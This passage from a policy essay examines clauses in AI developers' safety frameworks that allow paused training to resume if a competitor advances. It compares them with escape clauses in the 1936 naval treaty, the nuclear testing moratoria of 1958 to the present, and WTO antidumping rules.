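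The two largest developers with such policies currently keep them separate from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework, and the company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If OpenAI used its clause to lower a safeguard that it had also promised in its compliance framework, it would have to amend that framework or risk a penalty. If the safeguard appeared only in the voluntary policy, SB 53's duty to follow the compliance framework probably wouldn't cover it. For the same reason, SB 53 probably had little bearing on Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, although the law was already in force.

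Even where the law applies, amending a framework is easier than meeting the conditions of a clause like OpenAI's. A developer that amends its framework doesn't have to confirm what a rival has built or stay more protective than that rival. It could restart training on the day it changed the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

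## What happened to similar clauses in arms control and trade

Because no AI developer appears to have used a competitor clause, the best evidence of how such clauses work comes from governments. In 1938, Britain, France and the United States raised their limit on battleships after hearing rumours about Japan's battleships. In 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, although it had promised not to be the first to do so. American law has permitted nuclear tests since 1998 because other countries have carried them out, but the United States had not resumed testing by December 2025.

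### The battleship limits of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Japan had left the conference in January, so the signatories knew that a major navy might exceed these limits. They wrote separate clauses setting out when they could exceed the gun limit and when they could exceed the tonnage limit.

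Under Article 4, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the limit on gun calibre would automatically rise from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the Washington naval treaty of 1922 had not accepted the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Nobody had to show that the country was building anything. Japan, a party to the 1922 treaty, refused on 27 March 1937, according to a list of court exhibits in Cultural Japan, and the higher limit applied.

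An automatic release favours parties that have prepared for it. The two largest navies in the treaty could not make equal use of the freedom to fit larger guns. The United States switched its new North Carolina class to 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its King George V class because a redesign would have delayed ships it needed soon.

Article 25, which covered ships that broke the treaty's limits on size or guns, was much slower. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired such a ship, a member could depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the other members exactly what it planned and why. They would then consult to try to keep any departure to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every member could depart from the limits, even if it had never asked to, unless the members had agreed otherwise.

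That freedom would last until the treaty expired at the end of 1942, even if the outsider scrapped its ship. Another article did provide for restoring limits. It let a member at war suspend its obligations, but after the fighting the members were to consult on a date for bringing the limits back. The treaty also let a member alter its yearly building programme after an unforeseen change of circumstances, but another member's building within the limits did not count as such a change.

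#### Rumours about Japanese battleships

The higher tonnage limit came later, through diplomacy rather than the automatic clause, according to the naval history site Navy General Board.

By early 1938, Western governments had heard persistent reports that Japan was building battleships far above 35,000 tons. On 5 February, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for its building plans, and Japan refused a week later. The three governments gave notice under Article 25 that spring. On 30 June, they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches.

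The treaty's members acted on rumours and a refusal, which Article 25 allowed because it set no standard of proof. The rumours were true: Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato in November 1937. At roughly 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, she was larger than even the new limit allowed. Japan hid her so well that the Western navies did not learn her full size until after the war. If Article 25 had required the rigorous confirmation in OpenAI's clause, the members might have waited until the ship was at sea.

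But a refusal to answer is weak evidence, because a secretive navy will refuse whether or not it has anything to hide. Suppose the three governments had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Japan was building such ships. If Japan would refuse 95 per cent of the time when it was building them and 60 per cent of the time when it was not, the refusal should have raised their estimate only to 61 per cent. AI companies rarely describe their unreleased models to competitors, so a paused developer would learn even less from a rival's refusal.

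The consultation preserved a limit. Each government could have claimed complete freedom, but they agreed to raise the maximum by 29 per cent. Britain then designed its Lion class at about 40,550 tons, well below the new maximum. Because of the war, it completed none of the six ships it planned, so nobody can tell how long the higher limit would have held.

A battleship is much easier to observe than an AI model. It takes years to build in one of a few large dockyards, and the treaty defined in detail how to measure its displacement, yet rivals still misjudged the Yamato. Training a model takes months and is hard to see from outside, and there is no agreed measure of a model's danger that corresponds to tonnage.

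A second difference weakens the case for copying Article 25. A navy that responds to a rival's larger battleship by building its own can defend itself better, and the new ship doesn't threaten the navy. But a developer that responds to an uncontrolled model by training another creates a second danger to everyone, including itself.

### The nuclear test pause of 1958 to 1961

The first pause in nuclear testing was a set of separate promises, each with its own conditions. The Soviet Union suspended its tests on 31 March 1958. In *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, Cumming, the State Department's head of intelligence, suggested that Moscow was making political use of a normal gap between its test series. A conditional promise commits a country to very little when it knows that the other side is about to break the condition, and Moscow knew that the United States had scheduled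 tests for the summer. Once those tests went ahead, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that they relieved his country of its obligation.

On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed. Khrushchev, in *Replies of Mr. N.S. Khrushchev*, dismissed this as a way of evading an immediate halt. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The United States, which had not finished its current test series, and Britain stopped testing that day, but the Soviet Union continued.

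In the first week of the 1958 suspension of nuclear testing, Eisenhower declared that Soviet tests had freed the United States from its offer to stop testing (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 7 November 1958). He nevertheless continued the suspension "for the time being" and warned that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop too. It did stop, and none of the three countries involved, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, openly tested again for nearly three years. Eisenhower had treated the right to resume as separate from the decision to resume, and he used the interval to press for compliance.

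#### How the promises loosened

In August 1959, the United States and Britain extended their suspension of nuclear tests to the end of the year. *Atom Tests* (1959), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that the Soviet Union went further two days after the American announcement, pledging not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. Time magazine pointed out that the United States now had to either resume first and take the propaganda loss or let the pause continue.

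Some Americans were willing to accept that loss. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reports that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued that autumn for resuming tests, possibly underground, because the country must not fall behind in nuclear techniques. He did not claim that the Soviet Union had broken its pledge.

On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States would consider itself free to resume nuclear testing when the moratorium expired at the end of the year, but would give notice before any test. It did not test for another 20 months, so the lack of a binding promise did not by itself restart testing.

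The Soviet pledge referred to the Western powers without naming them, so Moscow could decide later whether France counted. French officials had said clearly in August 1959 that the pause did not bind them, as Papers Past's *French Bomb* records, and France began testing in the Sahara in February 1960. After the fourth French test, in April 1961, the Soviet delegate in Geneva did not mention it, according to Papers Past's *A-Test by France*. Three weeks later he threatened to resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again, as The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961) reported. An AI clause that refers to "another frontier developer" without listing any also lets the paused developer decide later which competitors count.

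#### The resumption of 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) lists the stated Soviet reasons, which included Western military preparations during the Berlin crisis, an alleged American plan to test a neutron bomb, and earlier Soviet warnings about French tests. The White House (1961) replied that the Soviet Union had created the Berlin crisis itself and was using it as a pretext.

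A week later, American intelligence agencies gave a more detailed explanation in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). The Soviet armed forces had a growing technical need for tests, most urgently for missile defence, and Berlin gave Khrushchev a political reason to show strength. In early 1961, Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August, the United States appeared not to have decided to resume soon, and the Soviet Union went ahead without that excuse. It had been preparing its test sites for many months.

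In January, the intelligence estimate in the State Department's *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* concluded that if the United States resumed testing, the Soviet Union would follow in time. The Joint Staff's director of intelligence objected that American tests might instead pressure the Soviet Union into accepting inspections. By July, the American press was reporting leaked claims that the Soviet Union had been testing secretly all along. The Spectator's *Test Case* (1961) called such charges excuses for resumption. The CIA's September estimate still left open whether any secret tests had taken place.

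President Kennedy ordered new American tests on 5 September (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first took place on 15 September. Five days before the order, a White House (1961) statement had expressed his complete confidence in the size of the American stockpile, so he does not seem to have feared an immediate military disadvantage. In ordering the tests, he wrote that the Soviet Union had left him no other choice in meeting his responsibilities to Americans and to other free nations.

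By the time of that first American test, a small one underground, the United States had announced ten Soviet explosions, three of them in the megaton range. The Soviet Union had chosen when to break the pause and prepared for it, so the United States had to catch up. An AI developer could gain a similar head start by assembling chips, data and staff for months before declaring that a rival had triggered its resumption clause.

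Outsiders would have more trouble noticing that an AI developer had resumed training than that a country had resumed nuclear testing. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the White House could announce the first explosion the same day, because a large blast in the atmosphere is very hard to hide. Small underground tests fed the suspicion that year. Training is more like those tests, and it doesn't produce even a faint seismic signal.

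### The American moratorium since 1992

In 1992, Congress passed a ban on American underground nuclear tests that would end if another country tested after September 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), President George H. W. Bush signed the measure on 2 October. It banned all American nuclear tests until July 1993 and permitted a limited number under strict conditions until September 1996. After that, it banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

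President Clinton chose not to conduct the tests the law permitted. In July 1993 he extended the moratorium until at least September 1994 and added his own condition, that no other nation test, according to the White House's *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993). If one did, he would order the Energy Department to prepare for tests while he asked Congress for approval, so testing would resume only after a further decision.

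China soon met the condition. On 17 September, the energy secretary warned Clinton in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993) of evidence that China was preparing to test on 5 October. More than 20 countries urged China not to test, but it did so on that date. The United States had almost three weeks' warning, and nobody needed to argue afterwards about whether the test had taken place.

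Clinton carried out his threat exactly. He ordered the department to get ready to test in 1994, and he left the decision open. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) listed what he would consider:

- how much new tests would improve the safety and reliability of American weapons
- whether China and others were responding to the call for a moratorium
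- progress in the talks on a comprehensive test ban
- the effect of American tests on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons

Only the second of these concerned whether other countries were refraining from testing. The rest concerned what the United States would gain or lose by testing, and the gains looked small. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Should Avoid New Nuclear Tests* counted 38 Chinese tests against 942 American ones, and at most 350 Chinese warheads against 9,000. Twenty-four senators from both parties urged Clinton not to resume testing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Senators reject tit-for-tat tests*, and he never did. When China tested again in August 1995, the White House's *Press Secretary Statement on China Nuclear Test* (1995) expressed regret and asked China to join a global moratorium.

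Separating preparation from resumption could suit an AI pause, since a developer that is ready to restart loses less by waiting. Preparations can also alarm others, as in the earlier example, where one company restarted because another had reserved chips. Clinton reduced that danger by publicly announcing his preparations and the conditions for using them.

#### A ban that ended without anyone testing

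India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which automatically ended the statutory ban on US testing. North Korea has tested since. Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* shows that the ban's wording was still in the US Code in 2026, 28 years after its condition was met. American presidents kept the moratorium as a matter of policy.

One reason is that the United States found substitutes for testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the country maintains its weapons with computer models and subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. It had conducted 34 of these experiments by May 2024. That August, the head of the agency responsible for the stockpile saw no technical reason to test.

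The other reason is that a general freeze favours the country with the most data. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by 1992. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that if the United States resumed testing, Russia and China could do so too and catch up.

A leading AI developer benefits from a freeze only if its followers also stop, and they would normally keep training while it paused. The United States can maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions through stockpile stewardship, but a developer can't match a rival's new abilities by maintaining its old model.

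### The testing order of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered new nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries, namely Russia and China. OAIMA's *Trump Directs Pentagon to Test Nuclear Weapons for First Time since 1992* (2025) noted that he gave very few details. In mid-December, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what, if anything, would change.

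What counts as testing on an equal basis depends on what other countries are doing, and governments disagree about that. Since 2019, the State Department has reported that Russia conducted weapons experiments with some nuclear yield. It has also raised concerns about China, because neither country is open about its activities. Both may regard very small yields as compatible with a test ban, while the United States, Britain and France interpret the ban as forbidding any yield. A US official who accepts the reports could argue that an equal basis already permits small American tests, while a Russian official who considers such experiments legitimate would see any American explosion as the first breach.

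President Putin had said that month that Russia would respond in kind if others tested. Each government has therefore tied its conduct to the other's, without an agreed definition of a test or a neutral body to settle disputes. An experiment that one side thinks is permissible could give the other a reason to resume testing. AI developers would face a similar dispute over what counts as training a dangerous model, for example if one of them kept improving an old model in small steps.

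Preparing a nuclear test takes long enough for the two governments to clear up a misunderstanding. The United States aims to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. Safety and environmental rules take up more of that time than the technical work, according to a 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences, and a president could waive them in a national emergency. By comparison, OpenAI restarted its paused training after 11 days in 2026, so AI developers would have far less time to discover a mistake.

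### Trade agreements and the antidumping exit

Trade offers many more cases than arms control, so researchers can compare countries statistically. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), the political scientists Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested whether an escape clause makes governments more willing to join an agreement and to promise more after joining. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner had predicted that it would in their model of such clauses.

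Kucik and Reinhardt studied antidumping, the main exit from commitments in the world trade system. Dumping means selling goods abroad below their normal value, usually the price at home. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can impose extra duties on dumped imports that harm its own industry, but it needs a domestic law and an agency to investigate complaints. Only some countries had these, so the researchers could compare countries that could use the exit with those that couldn't.

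Simply comparing WTO membership between countries with and without such a law would be misleading, because a country keen on trade may be more likely both to pass the law and to join. Suppose there are 50 keen countries and 50 wary ones, and the law has no effect on joining. If 80 per cent of keen countries pass the law and 90 per cent join, while 20 per cent of wary ones pass it and 30 per cent join, then 78 per cent of countries with the law will be members, compared with 42 per cent of those without it.

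Kucik and Reinhardt used statistical models designed to separate the effect of the exit from this kind of selection. After this correction, they found that countries with an antidumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. This is the best evidence that an exit can lead to deeper commitments as well as more signatures.

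The study's result depends on how well the models capture governments' reasons for adopting these laws, which nobody can observe directly. Ordinary tariff rates also normally leave out antidumping duties, so a country may be somewhat less open than it appears from its tariffs. The study measures the average effect of antidumping on cooperation, and does not establish that a looser exit would do better or that the same exit would work in an agreement with less valuable membership.

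WTO rules let a government exceed its tariff commitments to counter dumping, but they set limits that company policies on resuming development mostly lack. The government must investigate and find that dumped imports are harming its industry. It normally has to end the duty after five years unless a review finds that it is still needed. The government's own agency makes these findings, much as a company would decide for itself whether its conditions for resuming had been met, but the exporting country can challenge the duty before a WTO panel.

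Trade investigators can also compare prices from customs records and invoices, whereas a paused developer may know nothing about a rival's unreleased model. A mistaken decision to train a dangerous model may do irreversible harm, while a mistaken duty costs importers and exporters money. The study therefore supports the claim that exit clauses encourage parties to join and promise more, but it offers little evidence about how many false alarms an AI pause could withstand.

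### Why governments used some exits and ignored others

The arms control cases differ in how the exit opened and in how governments responded.

| Exit | How it opened | When its condition was met | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun limit, 1936 treaty | Automatically | By 1 April 1937 | The United States adopted larger guns; Britain kept its 14-inch guns |
| Article 25, 1936 treaty | After notice, consultation and three months | Early 1938, on unconfirmed reports | A higher limit by 30 June 1938 |
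| Eisenhower's offer, 1958 | By presidential decision | November 1958 | Suspension continued |
| Soviet pledge, 1959 | By Soviet decision | Disputed, because of French tests | Tests from 1 September 1961 |
| Clinton's condition, 1993 | By presidential decision, with approval from Congress | 5 October 1993 | Preparations, but no test |
| US law of 1992 | Automatically | May 1998 | No test by December 2025 |

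Countries did not always act quickly when a restriction ended automatically. The gun limit and the American test ban both ended this way, but the United States moved to heavier guns within months and had still not resumed nuclear testing after 27 years. The US Navy was about to build battleships in 1937 and wanted heavier guns, while American officials had little to learn from a nuclear test in 1998.

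The strength of the evidence did not determine whether governments acted either. China's 1993 nuclear test was beyond dispute, but Clinton did not resume American testing. The reports about Japan were uncertain, yet three governments acted on them within months. They feared falling behind if they waited for certainty, because ships took years to build. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 without a clear trigger, because its armed forces wanted the tests regardless of what France or the United States did.

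Visibility mattered more for what happened afterwards. Eisenhower's patience could succeed because everyone could see that the Soviet Union had stopped testing after November 1958. Japan never showed its plans, so the naval powers had no evidence to persuade them to return to the 35,000-ton limit. A paused AI developer that gave a rival time to comply would need a way to check whether the rival had done so, such as the inspections discussed earlier.

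A paused AI company probably differs most from the governments that held back in how much it loses by waiting. American nuclear weapons still worked after each foreign test, and the government had no customers to lose. A paused AI company can lose customers and staff every week. It is closer to the navies in 1938, except that it could use its exit clause in days instead of years.
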